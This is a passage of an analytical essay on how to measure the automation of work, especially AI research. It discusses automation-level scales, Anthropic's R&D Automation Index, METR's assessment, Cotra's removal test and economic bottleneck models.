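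Even where the strict reading is right about the task, it can mislead readers about how much work is left for people. Gupta and Kumar write labour's share of income as a function of the fraction of all tasks that people perform. Suppose people in a department do ten tasks of 40 hours each. The department automates one and adds a 4-hour task of supervising it. People now perform 10 of 11 tasks, so a count of tasks suggests that little has changed for them, but their hours have fallen from 400 to 364.

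The productivity effect could make up for the lost hours if the firm ordered many more projects. Suppose it used to run 50 a year, which took 2,000 hours, or about one full-time analyst. The same 50 now take 200 hours, so the firm would have to run 500 to keep her fully employed. At $50 an hour, a project used to cost $2,000. It now costs $300, assuming the agent's computing costs $100. If the number of projects rises by the same factor as the price falls, the firm will run about 333 of them and need roughly 1,330 hours of supervision, still a third less than before. Demand would have to respond more strongly than that to restore her hours, because part of the firm's spending now goes to computing.

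The result depends heavily on how many agents one person can supervise. Gupta and Kumar imagine a system that closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one reviewer who can catch the remaining errors across fifty such systems. They expect firms in that position to abolish the bookkeeper's job and keep a small team for exceptions. Reviewing would be a new task in their sense, but one reviewer would replace fifty bookkeepers. The figures are illustrative and are not evidence that one person could review fifty systems.

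There is better evidence that AI creates tasks of this kind. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked official records on earnings and hours to a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI chatbots. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the chatbots, as had about 17% of users whose employers promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related work was quality review or ethics and compliance. Some of the new work did not involve supervising a machine that had taken over the worker's own tasks. For example, many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI.

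Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other parts of their jobs. New tasks can therefore appear without measurably changing the total amount of work. But their late-2024 survey covered chatbots, which mostly helped people with work they were still doing, so it isn't evidence of what happens when an agent takes over nine-tenths of the hours in a project.

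Over long periods, new tasks have roughly made up for the ones that machines took over, but this is not guaranteed to continue. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement in the United States sped up and reinstatement weakened in the three decades before 2019. They attribute the slower growth of employment to these changes and to slower productivity growth.

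## The view that automation comes in degrees

The first two views both require classifying the analyst's 4 hours before deciding whether the agent automated the project. On the third view, automation is a matter of degree, so this step is unnecessary.

One reason to prefer degrees is that factors that have little to do with the machines can prevent "full automation". Suppose the mail-order firm gives all its customer research to agents, but keeps one employee who spends ten minutes a month suggesting questions for them to look into. She costs almost nothing and her suggestions are occasionally useful, so the firm keeps her. By a strict standard, the firm hasn't fully automated its research while she stays, even if agents do 99.9% of it. The same is true of a fleet of driverless cars with one person watching all of them from an office, or a company that keeps a human chief executive because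 the law requires one. Forecasting full automation then partly means forecasting when the last person will leave, which may depend on her wages or on the law.

An obvious reply is that the last person doesn't matter if she only prompts the agents. An agent that is given the rules of an art competition and told to enter still has to think of the picture, and the person who made the one-line request hardly took part. This reply works for someone who only starts the system, but not for the employee whose suggestions pay off, because she supplies something the agents hadn't thought of. It also depends on knowing that someone's part is small, which requires at least a rough measure of degree.

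### From ten levels to six

Engineers who design control systems have graded automation for decades. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, which differ mainly in who makes the decision. At level 1, the person decides and does everything. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level 10, it decides and acts without involving the person.

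In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that one system can be at different levels for different functions. They distinguished four functions, which were gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. The mail-order firm's agent may collect and analyse the sales records almost alone, while the directors decide whether to change courier. A single rating for the agent would have to combine a high level for the first two functions with a low level for the third.

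Both schemes suit an operator who shares control of a machine from moment to moment. The analyst sees only a few of the many decisions her agent makes in 30 hours, so rating her project requires a scale for whole tasks.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, proposes a version of O*NET for AI research in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). O*NET is a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in them. It is too coarse to describe AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe most of their work.

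Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the cycle of research. The category for running things, for instance, covers monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI generally split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Its researchers then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it.

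| Rating | Name | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Works in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task noticeably | Drives most of the work and reviews all of it |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large pieces of the task, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
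| 4 | Leads | Most of the task from start to finish, after a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and would welcome better ways to make them.

### Placing the 40-hour project

The analyst's project fits level 4. She made a high-level request, the agent did most of the work, and she corrected its course once and approved the report.

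Suppose, though, that late in the project she finds that the agent has tested four explanations and written up each one separately. She spends half an hour choosing the two that matter and combining them into a single argument. This raises her time from 4 hours to 4½, which is still 11% of the original 40. But she has now made an important decision and combined separate pieces of work, as the human does at level 3. One rater could therefore move the project down to level 3, while another could reasonably leave it at level 4, which also includes correcting the agent's course.

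Conversely, a better agent might cut her time from 4 hours to 1, and the project would stay at level 4. Since the rating can also change when her hours barely do, it isn't a reliable measure of how much time she spends.

This happens because each level combines several things, including how much of the work the AI does, how closely someone directs it and who makes the decisions. These usually change together, but not always. If the analyst had put the explanation about the courier in her first prompt, the agent could have worked for 30 hours without interruption. It would have looked more autonomous, even though the main idea still came from her.

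### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first figures from its R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company drew on internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. It put 26% of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above and none of the work it measured was at level 5, so roughly two-thirds or more was at level 3 itself. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a slightly different starting point, 1% in March, and adds that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly.

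These figures make a good case for the graded view, because people who define automation differently can all use them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Georgetown research centre held in July 2025, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation. The figure for August is probably above 90% by that definition, 26% if the AI must lead, and zero if it must work alone. People using these definitions could agree about everything that happened at Anthropic in August and still report very different amounts of automation. A yes-or-no answer would not show that the difference comes from their definitions.

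The names of the levels can mislead readers who haven't seen the table. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports the same finding with the stronger verb "drives". At level 4 a person still makes the request, steers the work and approves the result, but a reader could easily imagine Claude choosing the company's research directions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that the finding also doesn't mean Claude could build its own successor.

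### Claude as the rater

Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so Claude was largely judging how much of the work Claude had led. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

The records could also mislead a fair rater. An agent leaves a trace of nearly everything it does, but a researcher may work out the decisive idea on the way home and type only one line about it, which would make Claude's part look too large. But people may describe an agent's work as their own in Slack, which would make Claude's part look too small. It is hard to say which error is larger.

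Anthropic has used similar methods for other questions. To estimate how much autonomy people give Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude about anonymised transcripts. For a study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort sessions by type of work, then checked its labels against automatic logs, which don't depend on the model's classifications. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code.

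Logs don't record who led a project, so the nearest substitute would be to have people who know the work rate a sample of it without seeing Claude's ratings, and to count how often someone stepped in. If the raters disagreed with Claude mostly about whether work belonged at level 3 or 4, the 26% figure would be much less certain than the 90% figure.

The trend is probably more reliable than the level. If the same model rated both months from similar records and overrated Claude by the same amount, the rise would still be real. This reasoning would fail if a newer model did the rating in August, or if agents had begun to write more of the records.

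Surveying staff instead also has problems. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how the company's staff use the models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and how finely they divided the possible answers. It also noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

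### An outside assessment

METR has since examined Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026 it had access to staff interviews, data on computing and training, and results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers used the models mainly as assistants and not as replacements for their own work. That fits an index with most of the work at level 3 and none at level 5, though it doesn't confirm the 26%. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. He also promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

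METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. In informal polls on Slack, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Both figures can be right. Suppose AI makes half of a 40-hour project 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half. The first half then takes 1 hour 40 minutes instead of 20 hours, but the whole project still takes 21 hours 40 minutes, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if a large share of work is at level 4, research may not go much faster if everyone has to wait for the remaining work.

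Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Diario Popular adds that the index of model performance behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement.

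### What the 26% is a share of

Any measure of the share of work automated depends on how someone divides the work and weights the parts. Suppose a week of research consists of nine one-hour tasks that an agent leads and one 31-hour task that a person directs closely. Level 4 then covers 90% of the tasks but less than a quarter of the hours. Neither figure accounts for how important each task is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at the company, so review may matter more to the pace of research than its share of tasks or hours suggests.

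The share can also rise without any task moving up a level. For example, a team might do nine projects a month mostly by hand and let an agent lead one more. Because agent-led projects take the team little effort, it starts running ten of them a month, mostly on questions it would previously have ignored. Level 4 rises from 10% of the projects to 53%, yet people still do the same nine by hand. Something like this may well happen in software, where the Bun port was extra work of this kind. It would change what gets done without machines taking over work that people did.

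The list of tasks may also change. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo on the main findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share findings in other ways. If progress came to depend on methods unlike those of human researchers, a list based on human work might not reflect the change at all.

The levels are also only ranks. A task at level 4 is more automated than one at level 3, but nobody has established that moving from 3 to 4 saves as much labour as moving from 4 to 5. This makes averages hard to interpret. A team with every task at level 3 has the same average as a team with half its tasks at level 1 and half at level 5, but only the second team can leave half its work to run almost unattended.

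Counting the share above a given level avoids averages, but the result is sensitive to where the line is drawn. Suppose a company has 100 projects that would each take 40 hours by hand. In February its staff spend 5 hours on each of 25 projects and 20 hours on each of the other 75, and raters put all 100 at level 3. By August the first 25 take only 4 hours each, and the raters move them up to level 4. The share at level 4 has risen from zero to 25%, while human time has fallen from 1,625 hours to 1,600. Halving the time spent on the other 75 projects instead would have saved 750 hours, perhaps without moving any of them to level 4.

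These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's six-month rise probably reflects a larger saving. But the example shows why a 26-fold increase in work at level 4 doesn't necessarily mean a 26-fold increase in automation. Companies that publish the share of work at each level could make those figures far more useful by also publishing the human hours spent on it.

### Two versions of level 5

Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no human involvement". In Mint's account of Anthropic's index, level 5 requires the AI to work without a human in the loop. This difference brings back the problem of the last person. If the analyst only skimmed the finished report for ten minutes, she would have spent about 0.4% of the original 40 hours. The project could count as level 5 under Epoch AI's wording, but under the stricter wording it would be at level 4, the same level as projects that need 4 hours of expert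 attention.

The two accounts may also apply to different things. Epoch AI rates single tasks, such as noticing that a training run has gone wrong. Anthropic's level 5, as Mint describes it, covers a whole project, in which an AI identifies a problem, decides what work it calls for, develops and tests a solution, and puts the solution into use. An agent could do each part reliably on request well before anyone let it do them all in sequence. AI could therefore have been doing a good deal of routine work with little human review in August, even though nothing was found to be at level 5.

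Monitoring makes the strict version even harder to apply. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent could take it, and a second system selected roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week went to people. If the possibility of human review counts as having a human in the loop, no agent on the platform can reach level 5 while the company keeps its safeguards. If it doesn't count, an agent could reach level 5 even though a person might review its work. Epoch AI's wording works better here, because 50 transcripts a week among so many agents is clearly little involvement, but it still requires a decision about how much involvement is too much.

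### Time, headcount and capital share

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also treat automation as a matter of degree, ranging from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Three of the fourteen measures they propose can track automation without anyone judging who led a piece of work.

The most direct measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. The software might use AI to do the sorting, but it is much easier to check whether a researcher was reading the agent's code than whether the agent led the work.

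The analyst's proportions would change completely, from 40 hours spent entirely on the investigation itself to 4 hours spent entirely on directing and checking. If she filled the rest of her week with nine more such projects, the new proportions would stay the same even though she would be finishing ten times as much, so the firm would need to count completed projects too. The software also wouldn't record what she worked out away from her desk, or whether an hour of checking took more concentration than an hour of analysis. Some employees would object to having it on their computers.

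Headcount is simpler to measure, since personnel departments already have the numbers. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and seniority, and leave out people who build products or work in marketing. A drop in headcount could mean that AI has taken over some of the researchers' work or that funding ran out. A steady headcount is just as hard to interpret, because AI can make each researcher more valuable until it can replace her entirely. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that headcount could stay high, or even rise, as long as research depends on something only people can do. At the mail-order firm with one analyst and ten times as many reports, headcount would not change.

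The third measure is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. It should rise as a company replaces labour with machines. At the prices used earlier, the analyst's 4 hours cost $200 and the agent's computing costs $100, so the capital share of her project is a third, compared with almost nothing when she did it by hand. But if the price of computing halved, the share would drop to 20% without any work returning to her. In an AI company, spending on computing also covers training new models, and one very large training run would raise the share even if the researchers worked exactly as before. Another of the measures, a breakdown of computing by activity, would separate the cost of running agents for research from the cost of training.

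Chan and colleagues recommend using their measures together, since each has faults that others can make up for. For a single project, though, a record of how the analyst spent her 4 hours is still the best description, and a rating of 4 is less precise. Ratings are more useful to a company with thousands of projects and no record of anyone's hours. Neither ratings nor hours show whether the work could have been done without the person.

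## The view that the test is what happens when the humans are removed

On the fourth view, which can be called the removal test, the less usable output the firm would lose without the analyst, the more it has automated the project.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, applies a version of the test to whole sectors, such as farming, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Farmers have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, and their yields would probably fall by well over 90% without it. But if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand idle and people would starve just as they would have then. Cotra writes that in every major sector, removing the humans has always meant losing 100% of output.

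Cotra defines three thresholds. A sector reaches adequacy when the loss of output from removing the humans first drops below 100%, so that machines can just barely produce something by themselves. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would first slow it down more than removing all the humans. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached supremacy. A person with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their own on every move, but Cotra calls the human "pure deadweight" in that arrangement.

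Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy but probably not there yet. She expects that if agents replaced every human researcher, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wouldn't be totally shocked to be wrong. She earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and places this threshold somewhat beyond parity.

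### Twenty projects with and without the analyst

Suppose the mail-order firm has 20 questions like the one about why customers leave, and the analyst has 80 hours to spend on them. When she supervises the agents, the firm gets 18 acceptable reports. If the agents handled the same questions without her, 9 of their reports would be acceptable. Without the agents, she would finish 2 reports in her 80 hours.

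Without the analyst, the firm would lose 9 of its 18 reports, or 50%. Without the agents, it would lose 16, or 89%. These percentages add up to 139%, so they can't be shares of a whole. The agents alone produce 9 reports and the analyst alone produces 2, which makes 11. The other 7 require both, so they are lost whichever side is removed. Someone could split the 7 evenly and credit the analyst with 5½ reports and the agents with 12½, but that is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't change the 9 reports the firm would lose if she left.

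| Threshold | Condition | Acceptable reports from the agents alone, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removing the analyst costs less than 100% | 1 or more |
| Parity | Removing the agents costs more than removing the analyst | 3 or more |
| Cotra's "full automation" | Removing the analyst costs less than 25% | 14 or more |
| Supremacy | Removing the analyst raises output | 19 or more |

With 9 reports, the firm is well past parity but has not reached Cotra's full automation. Half the output depends on the analyst's 80 hours of supervision, though they are only 10% of the 800 hours that the 20 projects would take by hand. Measuring by her hours would therefore make the firm look much closer to full automation than it is. Each hour she supervises adds about 0.11 of a report, four and a half times the 0.025 she produces in an hour working alone, because a little redirecting can rescue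 most of an agent's work.

Counting only good reports also overstates the value of the agents' unsupervised work, because without the analyst the firm would receive 20 reports and not know which 9 to trust. Suppose a bad report does as much harm as a good one does good. The agents' reports would then be worth 9 minus 11, or −2, and the firm would be better off with none. With the analyst rejecting the 2 bad ones, the total is 18. Removing her now reduces the total by more than 100%, even though the agents are as capable as before. The test therefore has to count the damage from bad work as well as the good work lost.

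### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a removal test to define the automated coder, one of its main milestones. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an automated coder is an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. According to a footnote, if the company removed all its human coders and gave the AI 5% of its computing power, the company's project would go as fast as it would with only human coders and no AI.

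The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both versions are close to Cotra's parity because they compare AI alone with people alone, not with people and AI working together.

This makes an automated coder a weaker milestone than its name suggests. In its August update, the AI Futures Project gives one forecaster's median estimate that AI will make the company's coders about 20 times as fast when the milestone arrives. Suppose AI alone and people alone are then equally productive, and together they are 20 times as productive as either. Even if the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, losing the engineers would still cut its coding output by 95%, as would losing the AI.

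The milestone is also hard to connect to other measurements. The project used to rely mainly on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. But its forecasters disagree about the time horizon an automated coder would need. In a discussion of the April update, one AI Futures Project forecaster gives his median as 125 years and his colleague's as 1 year, both at an 80% success rate. They differ on how reliable the AI must be and on how to count the time for work that many people do in parallel. The August update gives more weight to the speed-up in coding, which is more clearly connected to the milestone.

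### Who has to leave

The result also depends on which people the test removes. If the mail-order firm's directors left along with the analyst, nobody would ask the agents anything. Cotra's 25% definition removes the technical staff of one company and leaves the managers, the chip factories and the people who maintain the power supply.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) uses the most extreme form of the test, the sudden death of every human. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could then keep making copies of itself indefinitely. Capability alone would not be enough. An AI might be able to run robots that maintain a power grid, but if people were still doing that work when they died, it might not get the robots built in time. Cotra sees it as an advantage that the test depends on deployment,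 because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can. She also expects a period when people still do a few scattered tasks and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

Weaker versions of the test keep some of the humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra asks the journalist Timothy B. Lee about an AI population that depends on only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee expects AI to reach something like this a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, since a robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile but somebody has to be there for the other 1%.

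Lee also imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down. The removal test would then show that those workers were irreplaceable even by other people. This is a problem for the test, because a sudden removal measures what particular people know as well as what kind of worker could learn the job. Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI on this knowledge by then, or that the AI could work it out by experiment. If so, the loss would be largest at first and then shrink, and a fair test would have to run long enough to show this.

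### Why a few hours can hold up everything else

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction p of the job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose 10% of the work can't be sped up, so p is 0.9. Making the rest 9 times as fast makes the whole job 5 times as fast, and making it 90 times as fast brings the total to only 9.1. The ceiling is 10, however fast the rest becomes. In the 40-hour project, the analyst's 4 hours are this 10%. If the agent took no time at all, the project would still take 4 hours.

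Amdahl's law treats the two parts of the job as fixed. Economists often use a more general formula, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another:

Y = (aH^r + (1 − a)A^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, H is the amount of human work and A is the amount of AI work. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to human work. The number r, which is at most 1, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the lower r is, the more each depends on the other.

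With r = −1 and a = 0.1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.1/H + 0.9/A)

As the amount of AI work grows, 0.9/A shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1 / (0.1/H), which is 10H. The firm therefore gets at most ten units of output for each unit of human work, however much AI work it uses.

That ceiling depends heavily on r. For any negative r it is a^(1/r) × H, which comes to about 3H when r is −2 and 100H when r is −½. When r is zero or higher there is no ceiling. So knowing that people do 10% of the work isn't enough to determine how much they limit the rest.

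When r is negative, as in the equation of Catalini and colleagues, output is zero without human work, so choosing a negative r assumes that AI is not yet adequate. The mail-order firm can't have a negative r, because its agents produce 9 good reports without the analyst. An r of about 0.53 fits its three results. At that value, a good supervisor still helps a great deal, but adding agent work can raise output without limit, whereas with a negative r a fixed amount of human work would cap it.

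### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the US economy. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, but the tasks depend on one another. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal only that of the remaining task, which they call a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

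Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate suggests that it matters a lot which tasks machines take over. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. That fits the weak-link account well, but the data are not strong. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify the automated tasks, which they call a heroic step, and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

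Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the importance economists give to weak links. AI optimists can accept that weak links matter and still expect them to disappear. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so explosive growth is hard to avoid if full automation is possible. Jones and Tonetti's model partly supports this, since growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in a model by Davidson and colleagues can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if automation spreads fast enough. The main disagreement is therefore about how long people will remain a bottleneck.

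In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study quality instead of quantity. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for those that remain and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy.

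Suppose a report's quality is the product of three scores, for framing the question, doing the analysis and checking the result. An analyst working alone scores 0.9 on the analysis but has to rush the other two tasks and scores 0.7 on each, so the report's quality is 0.44. An agent then takes over the analysis and also scores 0.9. With the time this saves, the analyst raises her other two scores to 0.9, and the report's quality rises to 0.73. The report is about two-thirds better even though the agent is no better at analysis than she was.

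If she left and the agent scored 0.5 on both framing and checking, the total would drop to 0.225, a loss of 69%. If a new agent did the analysis perfectly but was no better at framing and checking, the total would be 0.81 with her and 0.25 without her, which is still a loss of 69%. The removal test doesn't detect this improvement, just as it doesn't detect a thousand years of better farm machinery. It is therefore a poor measure of how much work machines have taken over, though it is a good test of whether people have become unnecessary.

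### Who writes the code at Anthropic

Figures on who or what produced the work have the opposite problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only code merged for production use, and Anthropic considers it conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and the rest of the code includes some that other software generated automatically.

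In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review code seem unlikely to type more of it than before, so Claude's true share is probably well above 80%.

Even a share of 99% would not show what would happen without the engineers. If they stopped using Claude and went back to their old pace, the company would lose seven-eighths of its new code, although Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If the engineers left, Claude might go on merging code for weeks, but the company would have nobody to choose what to build or notice when Claude was building the wrong thing.

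Anthropic describes its bottleneck in human code review as a sign of Amdahl's law. Claude now does part of the reviewing too, checking proposed changes for bugs before they can merge. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but the test doesn't show how many of the remaining bugs a human reviewer would catch today.

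### From eight times the code to researcher output

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more a researcher at Anthropic achieves, given eight times as much code. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, that new code is as valuable per line as old code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In the simplest version of his model, output is

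Y = C^½ × N^½

where C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else, such as thinking and writing. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times.

The result barely changes when Kwa varies how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so coding must become about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. With so much more time for other work, they still raise their overall output 2.75 times. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time on it, so coding needs to become only about 4.8 times as fast, and their overall output rises 2.91 times. The result is this stable partly by luck, because it varies least when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

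The assumption about the value of each line matters much more. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for a figure near the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write code of little value, perhaps because coding with AI is fun. Given all this, Kwa settles on about 2.5 times.

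Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush accepts that AI may have doubled a researcher's output, but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an increase in output of only about 1.6 times. Rush also has more doubts about which people the eightfold figure covers. His objections seem strong because they concern the value of a line of code, which can't be determined from Kwa's formulas. Anthropic could help by measuring how much of its new code people still use some months later.

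Anthropic had said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa sees no contradiction, because progress also depends on computing power. On one estimate he cites, if researchers achieved 2.83 times as much, the company's progress would be only 1.77 times as fast.

Kwa's estimate covers only half of the removal test. If AI has multiplied researchers' output by 2.5, removing the AI would reduce that output by 60%. His simplest formula can't be used to estimate the effect of removing the researchers, because it assumes that only they can do the work in N.

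### Whether anyone could observe a removal

One reader of the AI Futures Project's April update objected that the choice between engineers and AI is "a purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". A company that tried either option would fall behind its competitors and probably fail, so trying both would not settle which was worse. The project conceded the weakness and asked for a better idea. Cotra sees the same difficulty with adequacy. Nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it, so the first systems able to do it would probably go unnoticed.

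Another reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches what it pays its engineers. Spending is easy to observe, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company lost either its AI or its engineers. At the earlier prices, the mail-order firm pays the analyst $4,000 for her 80 hours and spends $2,000 on computing. By this measure she looks twice as important as the agents, even though losing the agents would reduce output far more.

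Humans are sometimes partly removed, as when Sumner's agents kept working on Bun while his team slept. But he had already tested their instructions and he checked the results later, so that night shows only that the agents could work unmonitored for a while. Removing the AI should be easier to study, and METR's early trial did this by letting developers use AI on some tasks but not others. Kwa reports, though, that developers now prefer working with AI too strongly for such a trial to be run.

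The objection shows that answers to the removal test are currently mostly guesses, but it doesn't make the test meaningless. Engineers can say what load would break a bridge without breaking it, because they have broken many smaller pieces of the same steel. Similarly, a firm could remove people from a sample of its projects to learn what would happen in the rest.

The mail-order firm could randomly assign projects to two groups before the analyst saw them. In the first group, she would supervise the agents as usual. In the second, the agents would receive only the directors' original request and the same computing budget. They could check each other's work but would get no human help. Outside experts would judge all the reports by a standard set in advance, without knowing which group each came from or giving the agents feedback. They would record how many reports were acceptable and how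 harmful each error was. To measure the effect of removing the agents instead, the analyst would do a random sample of the projects without them.

Further groups could show which part of her work matters. In one, she would write the brief and then leave, and in another she would only check the final report. In a third, a colleague with no training in analysis would take her place, to separate the value of her expertise from the value of having any person there. The agents would also need several months of such projects, with access to their earlier work, so that the firm could see whether the loss shrank as they learned.

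Twenty projects in each group would be too few. If 18 succeeded with the analyst and 9 without her, chance could easily explain a good part of the difference, so the true loss from removing her might be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, which includes Cotra's 25% line. With 200 in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to roughly 40% to 60%. Few firms have that many similar projects, but a large AI company does, and it could run the unsupervised ones on isolated systems where mistakes would do little harm.

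## How much human work supervised long tasks still take

The four views differ most when supervision is heavy. If the analyst spent only 5 minutes supervising her 40-hour project, even someone who counts all supervision as labour would have little objection to calling it automated. Only the removal test might still count against it, if those 5 minutes rescued the report. If she spent 25 hours, then under the first view she would have done much of the work, but under the second the agent could still have automated a 40-hour task and created a 25-hour one. So it matters how many hours people spend supervising and what they do in that time. OpenAI, Anthropic and several groups of researchers have published relevant figures, but most of these measure something else.

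### Agent hours at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and published data on how its researchers use agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 8-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The August figure means nearly 25 hours of agent running time for each day of a person's work, about the same as one agent running day and night.

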